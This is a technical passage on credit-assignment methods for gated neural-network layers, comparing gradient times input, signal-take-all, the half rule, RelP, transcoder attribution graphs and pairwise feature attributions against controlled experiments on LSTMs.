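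x ∂y/∂x = (x ∂z_A/∂x) z_B + z_A (x ∂z_B/∂x) = y + y

The input therefore receives the same credit once through each factor.

The doubling compounds when gated layers follow one another. In a stack of three bilinear layers with no biases, normalisation or residual stream, doubling the input multiplies the first layer's output by 2² = 4, the second's by 4² = 16 and the third's by 16² = 256, or 2⁸. The stack has degree 8, so the credits at its input sum to 8 times its output. If the final output is 24, the credits sum to 48 at the third layer's input, 96 at the second's and 192 at the first's.

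A uniform factor of 8 wouldn't change the ranking of the inputs, but a residual stream makes the factor vary, because some of the output passes through no gated layer and some passes through all three. Euler's theorem applies to each part separately. If the stream carries 10 units of output straight from the input and another 10 units through all three gated layers, gradient times input counts them as 10 and 80. It therefore exaggerates the contributions of features whose effects pass through many gates.

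SwiGLU is not exactly homogeneous because its gate contains the Swish function z·σ(z), where z is the gate's input. For this function, gradient times input gives

z·σ(z) + z²·σ′(z)

where σ′ is the derivative of σ. The second term is an error. At z = 2 the function equals 1.76, but the credit is 2.18. At z = −2 the function equals −0.24 and the credit is +0.18, which has the wrong sign. Mamba contains the same function, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues remove the error by freezing σ(z). The Swish then becomes a constant times z, and z gets exactly the function's value as its credit.

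### Signal-take-all

Arras and several of her co-authors originally proposed the signal-take-all rule for LSTMs. An LSTM's gates decide how much information enters, stays in or leaves its memory. They argue that the LSTM's designers meant the gates to control this flow, not to be information themselves. They also give a mathematical argument using deep Taylor decomposition.

The method searches for a nearby root point, a set of inputs for which the credit to be explained would be zero. It then approximates the function with a linear expansion around that point. Each input's credit is its change from the root point times the derivative there.

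In an LSTM, the gate passes through a sigmoid and the signal through tanh, a curve that runs from −1 to 1 and crosses zero at zero. The credit to explain is therefore

R = σ(z_g) × tanh(z_s) × c

where z_g and z_s are the gate's and the signal's inputs and c is a constant. Since the sigmoid never reaches zero, R can be zero only where z_s = 0. The nearest such point has the same z_g as the actual input. The gate hasn't moved, so it gets no credit. The signal gets

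σ(z_g) × z_s × c

because the slope of tanh at zero is 1. This is slightly too much. If z_s is 1, for instance, tanh(z_s) is only 0.76. If the LSTM uses no curve for the signal, or a ReLU, the expansion is exact and the signal gets precisely R.

The deep Taylor argument for signal-take-all depends on the gate being unable to reach zero, which isn't true of the gates in most current language models. In a bilinear layer with a gate of 3 and a signal of 8, the nearest way to make the product zero is to lower the gate by 3, not the signal by 8. Expanding from the point (0, 8) gives the gate 8 × 3 = 24 units of credit and the signal none, so the same method leads to a gate-take-all rule. A SwiGLU gate is also zero when its input is zero, so the argument gives no general support for signal-take-all there either. Arras and colleagues recognise that the rule depends on the activation functions, and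 note that an LSTM with sigmoids for both the gate and the signal suggests a different rule.

In practice, one can apply signal-take-all by freezing the gate at 3. The product becomes 3 × s, which is linear in the signal s, so ordinary gradients assign the signal a credit of 24.

The gate's value still affects how much credit each signal gets. At each step, an LSTM multiplies its memory by a forget gate and adds something new. If the forget gate is 0.9 at every step, 12% of an entry remains after 20 steps, and the rule gives the entry credit for that 12%. But if a word causes the forget gate to close and erase the memory, the rule gives that word no credit for the erasure, even though it changed the output, perhaps more than any other word did.

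Arras and colleagues propose redesigned LSTMs that partly avoid the problem. In one, the forget gate is always 1, and the other gates receive only the outputs of memory cells, never the current input. The current word can then have an immediate effect only through the signal. It can still influence later gates through the memory, but the rule gives it no credit for that influence.

### The half rule

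For the gate at the end of each Mamba block, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead freeze half of the product:

y = ½ z_A z_B + ½ [z_A z_B]

where the square brackets mark what stays constant. The value of y doesn't change, but every derivative is half as large. For factors of 3 and 8, the derivatives fall from 8 and 3 to 4 and 1.5, so each factor gets 12.

Freezing one factor would also conserve credit, so conservation is no reason to prefer either rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer theirs because it better preserves the direction of the gradient. The halved gradient (4, 1.5) points the same way as (8, 3), so it still shows which small change to the factors would raise the output fastest. Freezing the gate would instead give (0, 3). Preserving the direction is sensible, but it concerns small changes, and the credit is supposed to explain the whole output.

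They also report that the half rule did better than freezing the gate on a text task and an image task. But on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues found the half rule almost no better than random at identifying the important words, while signal-take-all did well.

MambaLRP doesn't use the half rule for every product. Mamba updates its state as

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜhₜ

and computes A, B and C from the input. These are gates too, since they determine how much of the old state and the new input to keep. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues freeze all three, which amounts to signal-take-all. The same input can therefore earn half of the credit by setting the gate at the end of the block, but nothing by setting the gates on the state.

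With two factors, the half rule agrees with the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients for a zero baseline. With three, its result depends on how the programmer grouped the multiplications. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the half rule gives 12 to the factor of 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the factor of 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The Shapley value is 8 for each factor in both cases.

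### Replacement models and RelP

Activation patching requires a separate run for every activation one wants to test. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches at once by multiplying each activation's change by its gradient, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep this procedure but replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

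score = (patched activation − original activation) × ρ

Here ρ is the derivative in a modified copy of the network, which Arora and colleagues call a replacement model. On the prompt in question, the copy computes exactly the same activations as the original. Only its derivatives differ, because some quantities are frozen:

| Operation | What stays constant | What earns no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Swish, z·σ(z) | σ(z) | The effect of z on σ(z) |
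| Gate × signal | Half of the product | Neither factor loses all its credit |
| Attention, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ | The attention weights Aᵢⱼ | The queries and keys |
| RMSNorm, x/RMS(x) | RMS(x) | Each entry's effect on the divisor |

Freezing the attention weights and the normalisation divisors makes attention and normalisation homogeneous of degree 1, in the sense of Euler's theorem. Together with the half rule for gates, this keeps the total credit constant as it passes through the network, apart from what the biases absorb. The method also takes little compute, with Arora and colleagues using one backward pass for RelP and ten for Integrated Gradients.

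The drawback is easiest to see in attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the relevant entries of their value vectors are 10 and 2. The output is 9.2, with 9 credited to the first position and 0.2 to the second. If a different query had made the weights equal, the output would have been 6. The query is responsible for that difference of 3.2 but gets no credit for it.

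Conservation also holds only for a zero baseline. In the running example, suppose the patch sets the gate from 3 back to 1 and the signal from 8 back to 2. Plain attribution patching multiplies each change by the full derivative, which gives −2 × 8 = −16 for the gate and −6 × 3 = −18 for the signal. These are the exact effects of patching each one alone, because a product is linear in each factor while the other stays fixed. The half rule gives −8 and −9, which are half the real effects of the single patches and sum to −17, although patching both lowers the output by 22.

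Even so, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP tracked the effects of real patches more closely than plain gradients did, including in GPT-2. GPT-2's MLPs have no gates, so the improvement there can't come from the half rule. It must come from how RelP treats normalisation, attention and activation functions, whose gradients can predict the effects of large changes poorly.

The choice of rule can greatly affect which components are included in a circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared RelP with a method that averages gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does. The average rank correlation between the two methods' scores for the same components on the same example was only 0.36.

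### Edges in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLP with a transcoder, a separate network that reads the same residual stream and learns to reproduce the MLP's output with a small number of active features. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, called its pre-activation. If that sum exceeds a threshold, the feature is active and adds its own direction to the stream in proportion to its activation. Otherwise, it adds nothing. Because the transcoder never multiplies one activation by another, they don't have to decide how to divide credit for a gated neuron's product between its factors.

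The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP perfectly, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining error as a constant, which makes the replacement match the original model's output exactly. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors. The result is an attribution graph, in which most nodes are active features and each edge is one node's contribution to another.

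Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, use the same construction for a model that also takes images. They write the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t as

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is a virtual weight. The virtual weight combines the direction that s writes, the way the frozen network carries that direction forward, and the direction that t reads. The edges into t then sum to its pre-activation:

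h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

plus any bias. This is exact, and it is the same weight-times-activation formula that works in a linear layer.

Suppose a source feature writes 1 unit to the stream for each unit of its activation. An attention head doubles what it reads and has an attention weight of 0.6, so it passes on 1.2 units. The normalisation before the target divides this by 3, leaving 0.4. The target reads this with a weight of 5, so the virtual weight is 0.4 × 5 = 2. If the source's activation is 4, it contributes 8. If the attention weight had been 0.3, the source would have contributed 4. The features that determined the attention weight receive no credit in either case.

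In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) state that the effects between features in their transcoder graphs are exact given the model's attention patterns and normalisation denominators. They used these graphs to show how Qwen-3 14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". Features for "accountant", a word the model has not yet written, contribute to features that favour "an". Qwen-3's MLPs are gated but the transcoders are not, so a graph can't show whether a feature acted through an MLP's gate or through the signal that the gate multiplies.

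Replacing the gated MLP with a transcoder doesn't remove interactions either. Suppose an MLP multiplies two features, so that it produces an output only if both are present. A transcoder can imitate this with a feature that adds 1 for each input present and has a threshold of 1.5. When both inputs are present, the pre-activation is 2, and the graph shows two edges of 1. But removing either input lowers the pre-activation to 1, below the threshold, and turns the feature off. The edges correctly divide the pre-activation between the inputs, but the interaction now comes from the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their linearity applies only to the pre-activation.

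They also acknowledge that freezing attention limits what the graphs can explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" token but doesn't show why the model attended to that token. In another example, they ask the model when the Second World War ended and offer 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph attributes the answer "B" mainly to the letter B in the prompt and leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct. They report many cases in which this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

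The frozen divisors seem to matter less for explanations of this kind than for predicting interventions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing divisors are why the replacement model often gets the size of an intervention's effect wrong even when it gets the direction roughly right.

### Credit for pairs of features

One can also keep the product and credit pairs of features instead of single ones. In a bilinear layer, this gives an exact sum without freezing anything. If the input x is a sum of features with activations aᵢ and directions dᵢ, a neuron with gate weights w_g and signal weights w_s computes

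h = (w_g · x)(w_s · x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ (w_g · dᵢ)(w_s · dⱼ)

Each term belongs to one feature acting through the gate and one acting through the signal.

For the neuron with features A and B, there are four terms:

| | A through the signal (6) | B through the signal (2) |
|---|---|---|
| A through the gate (2) | 12 | 4 |
| B through the gate (1) | 6 | 2 |

The terms 12, 4, 6 and 2 sum to 24 and also predict every ablation of A and B. Removing A eliminates the 12, 4 and 6, so the total falls by 22. Removing B eliminates the 4, 6 and 2, so the total falls by 12.

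Each rule for single features reduces the table's four numbers to two, one for each feature. Signal-take-all assigns each term to the feature on the signal side, so A gets 12 + 6 = 18. The half rule splits each term equally between the gate side and the signal side, so A gets 12 + 2 + 3 = 17. Gradient times input assigns each term in full to both sides, so A gets 12 twice, plus 4 and 6, which is 34.

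For a whole bilinear layer, the amount that the layer writes in a chosen output direction is

xᵀQx

where Q is a matrix with one weight for every pair of inputs. The training fixes Q, so researchers can examine the interactions without choosing a prompt. They can also rewrite the expression as a sum of squares:

xᵀQx = Σₘ λₘ (eₘ · x)²

where the eₘ are the eigenvectors of the symmetric part of Q, and the λₘ are its eigenvalues. This needs only as many terms as x has entries. Pearce and colleagues (2025) use such eigenvectors to interpret bilinear MLPs from their weights. If A and B both have activations of 1, the neuron above reduces to two squares worth 24.02 and −0.02, so a single combination of A and B explains almost all of its output.

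The Swish in SwiGLU prevents an exact expansion into pairs of features. Freezing σ(z) at its value for one prompt would make the neuron a constant times a bilinear product, which would restore the pairs for that prompt. This would keep the product of gate and signal but still ignore how the features affect σ(z).

Attention scores are a more natural place for pairs because they are already bilinear. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this to fill the gap in the attribution graphs. They first write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, with the help of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct activations from a few active features. A head's score for a query position q and a key position k then becomes

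score = x_qᵀ W x_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (uᵢᵀ W uⱼ) + bias and error terms

where W combines the head's query and key weights, aᵢ and bⱼ are feature activations at the two positions, and the u's are the features' directions. If the layer begins with a normalisation, they replace it with a linear approximation first.

Pairs of query and key features can distinguish mechanisms that look the same in single-feature scores. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the model has to produce "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" features at the query interact with "token after Mary" features at the key and that, separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with one another. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle, are weak.

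Suppose each of the two matching pairs adds 2 to the score and the cross terms add nothing. Each query feature and each key feature then accounts for 2. If all four pairs added 1 instead, these totals would be the same. But removing the "Mary" feature from the query and the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key would lower the score to 0 in the first case and only to 1 in the second.

For the multiple-choice question, the pairs show that features for a correct answer raise attention to 1945. Part of this effect comes from the bias on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option. This account comes much closer to explaining the answer than an edge from the letter B does.

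The scores still pass through the softmax, which compares positions with one another. A pair that adds 2 to the score of every position leaves all the attention weights unchanged. Explaining why a head attended to one token may therefore require looking at the pairs for tokens to which it gave little weight. Kamath and colleagues can compute these pairs but have no automatic way of finding the important ones.

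To connect the scores to the rest of the graph, they also calculate how much of each edge passes through each attention head. For head h, this amount is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their directions, and V_h and O_h are the head's value and output weights. The attention weight is a frozen factor here. The edge's contribution still belongs to the source feature, and the pairs separately explain the score behind the attention weight. The two accounts are in different units, so neither tells us how much of the target's activation to credit to a feature of the query. The method also uses sparse autoencoders in place of transcoders, which means that contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear.

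The number of terms is also a problem. Ameisen and colleagues, who had already suggested this approach, warned of a "quadratic explosion in complexity". Their graphs have about 100 active features at each position, so one head would have about 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A 100-token prompt has 5,050 pairs of positions if each token attends to itself and all earlier tokens, so a single head would have about 50 million terms. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and examine the largest, which works well only if a few terms dominate.

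Tracing products back through several layers is harder because the number of features in each term doubles with every bilinear layer, reaching eight after three layers. A hundred features can form 5,050 products of two, but about 326 billion products of eight.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space shared by a single attention head's queries and keys into a few interpretable low-rank components. A high attention score arises when a query and a key align within these components. The head can then be described by a handful of matching rules instead of thousands of individual pairs, just as eigenvectors shorten the description of a bilinear MLP.

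## Controlled experiments in which the right contributions are known

The rules for gated layers assign the gate different amounts of credit in 3 × 8, and checking for conservation can't show which rule is right because most of them conserve credit. A more direct test is to train a network on a task so simple that everyone agrees on what each input contributed, and then see which rules recover those contributions.

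### Adding and subtracting with one memory cell

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. The input at each step has two slots, one holding a number and the other holding zero. The number is in the first slot at the two randomly chosen positions that count towards the answer, and in the second slot everywhere else. If the two numbers that count are 0.9 and then 0.6, their contributions to the difference of 0.3 should be 0.9 and −0.6.

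The numbers had absolute values between 0.5 and 1, and could be positive or negative for addition but only positive for subtraction. Each network had one memory cell and 17 parameters. The networks trained on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps, with 2,500 sequences of 11 or 12 steps for validation and 2,500 of 13 or 14 steps for testing. Only about half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction reached a good solution. Arras and colleagues used 50 networks per task, all with a mean squared error below 0.0001, so a wrong explanation can't be blamed on errors in the network's arithmetic.

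They compared the four rules for products against gradient times input, occlusion (setting one position to zero and measuring the change in output) and contextual decomposition, which splits an LSTM's state into a part due to one input and a part due to the rest. The table gives averages over the 50 networks, in percent. For each task, the first two columns show the correlations between a number and its credit, and the third shows the share of all credit, ignoring signs, that went to the two relevant positions.

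| Method | Add: first number | Add: second number | Add: share | Subtract: first number | Subtract: second number | Subtract: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient times input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
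| Half rule | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Absolute rule | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| Proportional rule | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

The bottom three rules fail even on addition. The proportional and absolute rules give the two positions that count roughly the share they would get if credit were spread evenly over 13 or 14 positions, which is about 15%. Arras and colleagues also measured the squared gap between the output and the total credit of the two positions. On addition, it averaged 1.1 for the half rule and 1.3 for the other two. It would have averaged about 1.17 if both positions had received no credit.

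The half rule fails because each step backwards sends half of the memory's credit to the forget gate, so after ten steps less than a thousandth remains on the direct route through the memory. The rest goes to gates, which also take the irrelevant numbers as input. This would explain why the rule did worse on the first number than on the second, which is closer to the end.

The problem is much smaller in MambaLRP, which applies the half rule only once per block, so the LSTM result isn't strong evidence against that method.

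Occlusion and contextual decomposition pass on addition but fail on subtraction. Arras and colleagues point out that a network can add the two numbers without tracking their order, but to subtract them it has to store which came first, and it uses its gates for this. They suspect that the gates saturate, which makes the linear approximations in contextual decomposition inaccurate. For occlusion, they suspect that the network responds unreliably to sequences with only one number that counts because it was never trained on any. Occluding any position also gives the network a pair of zeros, which never occurs in training, so even removing an irrelevant number can change the output.

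Signal-take-all still gives the right scores on the new task, as expected if the network's signals carry the numbers and its gates mostly control what happens to them. Gradient times input also gives the right scores, but this is less interesting because the method depends only on how the output responds to the inputs. It would work for any network that has learned the sum and its slopes accurately, whatever the gates do. The doubling at each product doesn't appear in the final scores because the output as a whole is proportional to the two numbers.

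### Deleting words

In a second experiment, Arras and colleagues explained an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. The LSTM classified 46.3% of full sentences correctly. They deleted one, two or three words from each of 1,849 sentences that had at least ten words, in order of the words' credit for the true class, and measured the change in accuracy. They rescaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and occlusion measured in probabilities scores 100.

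| Method | Most supportive words first, correctly classified sentences | Most opposing words first, misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, measured before the softmax | 96 | 50 |
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Proportional rule | 15 | 11 |
| Half rule | −3 | 3 |
| Absolute rule | −1 | −1 |

Nobody knows the true contributions here, and occlusion has an advantage because it already measures what happens when a word is removed. It is therefore impressive that signal-take-all, which needs one forward and one backward pass, matches the version of occlusion that uses the same output. Gradient times input does much worse than signal-take-all, probably because a sentiment classifier is not a linear function of its inputs, and this weakness was not visible in the arithmetic tasks.

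They also tested short phrases in which one word modifies another. For phrases like "very good", signal-take-all gave the intensifier an average credit of 1.1 and the positive word 4.5 towards the very positive class. For negated positive words, the negation got 2.5 towards the negative class and the positive word −1.4. "Very" and "not" got credit, even though they might be expected to act as multipliers and get none under this rule, because a word feeds the signals as well as the gates. The averages include only phrases that the classifier had classified as intended, so they don't show how often it treats modifiers this way.

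### More memory cells and simpler LSTMs

In the companion chapter, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues extended the deletion test to five words, and the four rules compared much as before. They also found that signal-take-all does worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells. They suspect that larger networks store the numbers partly in their gates, where the rule can't detect them, and note that this can also happen on addition if all the numbers are positive. Signal-take-all's good result therefore depends on how the network solved the task, and a network with one memory cell has few other ways to solve it.

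One response is to change the network. The chapter proposes three simpler LSTMs:

- The first is the design already described, with a forget gate fixed at 1. It adds only positive amounts to its memory, so that a later contribution can't cancel an earlier one.
- The second also drops the output gate, so that later inputs can't hide what is already in the memory.
- The third has no gates at all. Its memory is a plain sum of what each step adds.

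Without gates, the network has no product to divide among factors, though it still applies nonlinear functions before and after the sum. Arras and colleagues expect that the simplified networks could in principle solve the same problems but might need more memory cells.

They tried the second design on a small game in which an agent moves left or right along a line and can pick up a moneybag and coins. Only coins collected after the moneybag earn a reward, and the agent receives the whole reward at the end. The LSTM learned to predict that reward from the sequence of events and actions. Signal-take-all credited the coins but not the moneybag. The proportional and half rules credited the coins, the moneybag and the moves that led to the moneybag.

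This reverses the ranking from the arithmetic tasks because the network had learned to count coins only once the moneybag had opened the input gate. The moneybag therefore acted through the gate and the coins through the signal. If three coins worth 1 each follow the moneybag, the reward is 1 × 3, and without the moneybag it is zero. If the network computes exactly this product, signal-take-all gives the coins a total of 3 and the moneybag 0, while the half rule gives the moneybag 1.5 and each coin 0.5. The half rule's values are also the Shapley values, with the absence of each item as the baseline.

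A ratio can express that the moneybag is indispensable, because removing it multiplies the reward by zero. But the moneybag's own factor is undefined because the baseline is zero. The game provides limited evidence, since the chapter illustrates the rules on individual sequences and gives no success rate. Some credit also got stuck in the input gate at the first step.

### What a sum can't test

In both arithmetic tasks, the true answer is a sum. The tasks can show which rule recovers that sum through the gates, but not whether a product should be divided into additive shares or multiplicative factors. A multiplicative account can't be applied to addition, where the output can be negative and the natural baseline is zero.

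The choice of correlation as the measure also matters. Suppose the task is to multiply two numbers between 0.5 and 1. With a zero baseline, each number's exact Shapley value is half the product, which has a correlation of only about 70% with the number. With a baseline of 1, the correlation rises to 98.7%, compared with 99.6% for the number's logarithm. An additive account could therefore appear to fail or to do nearly as well as logarithms, depending on the baseline. It also isn't obvious that a number's credit in a product should be proportional to the number.

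A larger study has the same limitation. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated data from

Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + βₚg(Xₚ) + noise

where g is a straight line or some other curve. They trained 200 networks per setting, usually with 12 features, and compared each feature's scores with its true term in the sum. With feature averages as the baseline, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT correlated strongly with the true effects, as did methods based on Shapley values. Gradient times input, whose implicit baseline is zero, did much worse on curved effects.

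Koenen and Wright conclude that attribution methods give different results mainly because they use different baselines. This is convincing for sums, where each feature has its own term and there is no interaction to divide. For products, methods can give different attributions even with the same baseline, as the rules for 3 × 8 do. Koenen and Wright state that their data contain no interactions and leave those for future work.

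### Products in the true answer

Some experiments do build products into the data. Besides their test with twenty interactions, Janizek and colleagues used a dataset with five independent features and a label equal to the sum of their ten pairwise products. They ranked the pairs by several interaction scores, and the ranking from Integrated Hessians came closest to the true one.

The experiments on this dataset didn't include scores for single features, but those scores can be calculated. For example, if the feature values are 2, 1, 1, −1 and −1, the label is −2. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each feature half of each product it takes part in, so the scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and −1.5. The largest feature scores 0 because its four products, 2, 2, −2 and −2, cancel. That score correctly predicts the effect of removing the feature, which leaves the label at −2, but only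 the scores for pairs show that the feature is active. Logarithms don't help because the label is a sum of products with different signs.

Averaging over many inputs can also hide a product. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses simulated data in which the strength of the interactions and the correlation between features can vary separately. If two features are independent and average zero, their expected product is zero at every value of either feature, so a curve of the average output against one feature is flat. If the features have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5, the expected product is half the square of the plotted feature, so the curve bends. The curve therefore depends on how the features vary together, even though the network multiplies them in the same way.

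Other tests define the correct answer as additive. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) uses a dataset of functions built from additions and multiplications, and defines the correct contributions by splitting each product equally among its variables. It then compares how accurately several baselines recover those values. This can reveal a bad baseline, but a method that reported multiplicative factors would fail by definition.

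*mSHAP*, the method for products of two models, has a similar problem. Its simulations compare four ways of dividing the leftover discrepancy: equally, or in proportion to the provisional scores, their absolute values or their squares. They use KernelSHAP, a general method for estimating ordinary Shapley values, as the benchmark, and give each score up to 3 points for matching the sign, size and rank of the KernelSHAP estimate.

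In the running example, with the two states as the reference sample, the provisional scores are 6.5 for the gate and 7.5 for the signal, and the discrepancy is −3. Splitting the discrepancy equally gives 5 and 6, the exact Shapley values, while splitting it in proportion to the scores gives 5.11 and 5.89. Both pairs add up to 11, the output of 24 minus its average of 13. The simulations can therefore identify a good shortcut to the additive answer. The paper acknowledges that KernelSHAP is an estimate and not necessarily the truth.

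Even when the formula behind the data is known, a trained network may compute something else. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that a network is not guaranteed to use the features its designer intended, as seems to happen when a larger LSTM stores numbers in its gates. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) therefore runs each simulation twice, once on the true function and once on a model fitted to the data. Errors that appear only in the second run may come from the fitted model, for example from interactions that the true function does not contain.

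None of these experiments compares an additive with a multiplicative account on a network that has to compute a known product, and no published experiment seems to do so. The closest is Bouneder and colleagues' comparison of X-SHAP with ordinary SHAP, which used tree models and real data without known effects. Besides the feature rankings, they compared X-SHAP's curves for the effect of single features, such as a driver's age, with conventional ones. The shapes agreed, and they attributed most of the difference in level to their use of geometric means.

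A direct test could be as small as the arithmetic tasks. A researcher could train a network to multiply two positive numbers, then check how well each account predicts the output when one of the numbers changes. For an exact product, the multiplicative account's ratios would predict better by construction. The experiment would show how much of that advantage remains when the network only approximates the product or adds several products together.

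## Tests on trained recurrent networks

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but researchers have tried both accounts on LSTMs trained to read text. In *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, Murdoch and Szlam (2017) split an LSTM's output into one factor per word. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) replaced the factors with a sum of two parts. Nobody knows how much each word truly contributes to a film review's classification, so the researchers had to judge their scores indirectly.

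### One factor per word

An LSTM updates its memory cells at each word t:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜuₜ

Here cₜ is the memory after the word, fₜ the forget gate, iₜ the input gate and uₜ the new content, which is the signal in this product. After the last word, T, an output gate o_T multiplies tanh(c_T), and a linear layer with weights w turns the result into a score for a class:

z = w · (o_T ⊗ tanh(c_T))

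Because the softmax exponentiates z, a sum over words in z is a product over words in exp(z). The memory starts at zero, so tanh(c_T) is the total of its changes from one word to the next. Murdoch and Szlam therefore give word j the factor

βⱼ = exp(w · (o_T ⊗ (tanh(cⱼ) − tanh(cⱼ₋₁))))

Each factor is the cell-difference score for one word. When the factors are multiplied together, the intermediate values cancel, leaving exp(z). The score's weakness is that it measures a word's effect on the memory when the word was read, even if later forget gates erased that effect. Murdoch and Szlam found that it flagged many irrelevant words.

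Their other score follows each word's addition to the end of the text. Applying the update formula repeatedly gives

c_T = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T, with eⱼ = (fⱼ₊₁ × … × f_T) × iⱼuⱼ

and the factor for word j becomes

γⱼ = exp(w · (o_T ⊗ (tanh(e₁ + … + eⱼ) − tanh(e₁ + … + eⱼ₋₁))))

This is the cell-decomposition score. Its factors multiply at the output but come from a sum in the memory. Each term of that sum is itself a product of gates and a signal.

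A small example shows how much the two scores can differ. One memory cell has an output gate of 1 and a class weight of 3. The first word sets the cell to 2. The second word adds nothing to the cell but sets its forget gate to 0.1, which leaves 0.2, so exp(z) = exp(3 × tanh(0.2)) ≈ 1.81.

| | First word | Second word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-difference score | 18.0 | 0.10 | 1.81 |
| Cell-decomposition score | 1.81 | 1 | 1.81 |
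| exp(z) divided by its value without the word | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

In the last row, we assume that removing one word does not change the other word's gates or content. The cell-difference score is correct for the second word but ten times too high for the first. The cell-decomposition score is correct for the first word but, like the signal-take-all rule, gives the second no credit for the erasure. Both sets of factors multiply to exactly the right total, so we can't use completeness to choose between them.

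### Phrases as classification rules

To compare the scores, Murdoch and Szlam used them to find phrases of one to five words that indicate a class. They multiplied the factors of the words in a phrase, averaged the product over every occurrence of the phrase, and divided the average for one class by the average for the other. Then they built a simple classifier that checks the phrases from the highest ratio down and assigns the class indicated by the first one it finds in the text. If the scores identify what the LSTM relies on, this classifier should recover much of the LSTM's accuracy.

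They tested this on Yelp reviews, which average 160 words; single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank); and WikiMovies, a set of questions about films with Wikipedia articles that contain the answers. For WikiMovies, each phrase ends in a slot for the answer, as in "written by" followed by a name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Yelp | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | WikiMovies |
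|---|---|---|---|
| The LSTM itself | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Phrases from cell-decomposition scores | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Phrases from cell-difference scores | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Phrases from gradient scores | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

Including the forget gates improves results by about 5 points on Yelp and WikiMovies. On the Treebank, the cell-difference score is ahead by 1.2 points, or about 22 of 1,821 test sentences, which could easily be due to chance. Murdoch and Szlam attribute the larger gap on Yelp to the length of the reviews, since there are more chances in a longer text to flag a word that no longer matters.

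The advantage on WikiMovies is also uneven across question categories. In 7 of the 13, all three scores give results within 2 points of one another. The cell-decomposition score is well ahead of the cell-difference score only for questions about a film's genre (65% against 42%), tags (44% against 30%) and writer (79% against 72%).

The gradient scores were a weak baseline. Murdoch and Szlam describe them as the length of the derivative of the loss with respect to a word's vector, which has no sign and so can't separate words that support a class from words that oppose it. They also added the gradient scores within a phrase but multiplied their own. Because the comparison changes both the scores and the way they are combined, it doesn't show that factors work better than sums.

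A further problem is that accuracy measures agreement with the correct labels, not with the LSTM, so a phrase can predict the label well even if the LSTM hardly uses it. A naive Bayes classifier on single words had already reached 82.6% on the Treebank, more than any of the phrase lists, and it explains nothing about the LSTM. The phrase test mixes what Murdoch (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, later called predictive accuracy (how well a model fits the data) and descriptive accuracy (how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned). The test is still reasonable for ranking scores, because they all come from the same LSTM and go through much the same procedure.

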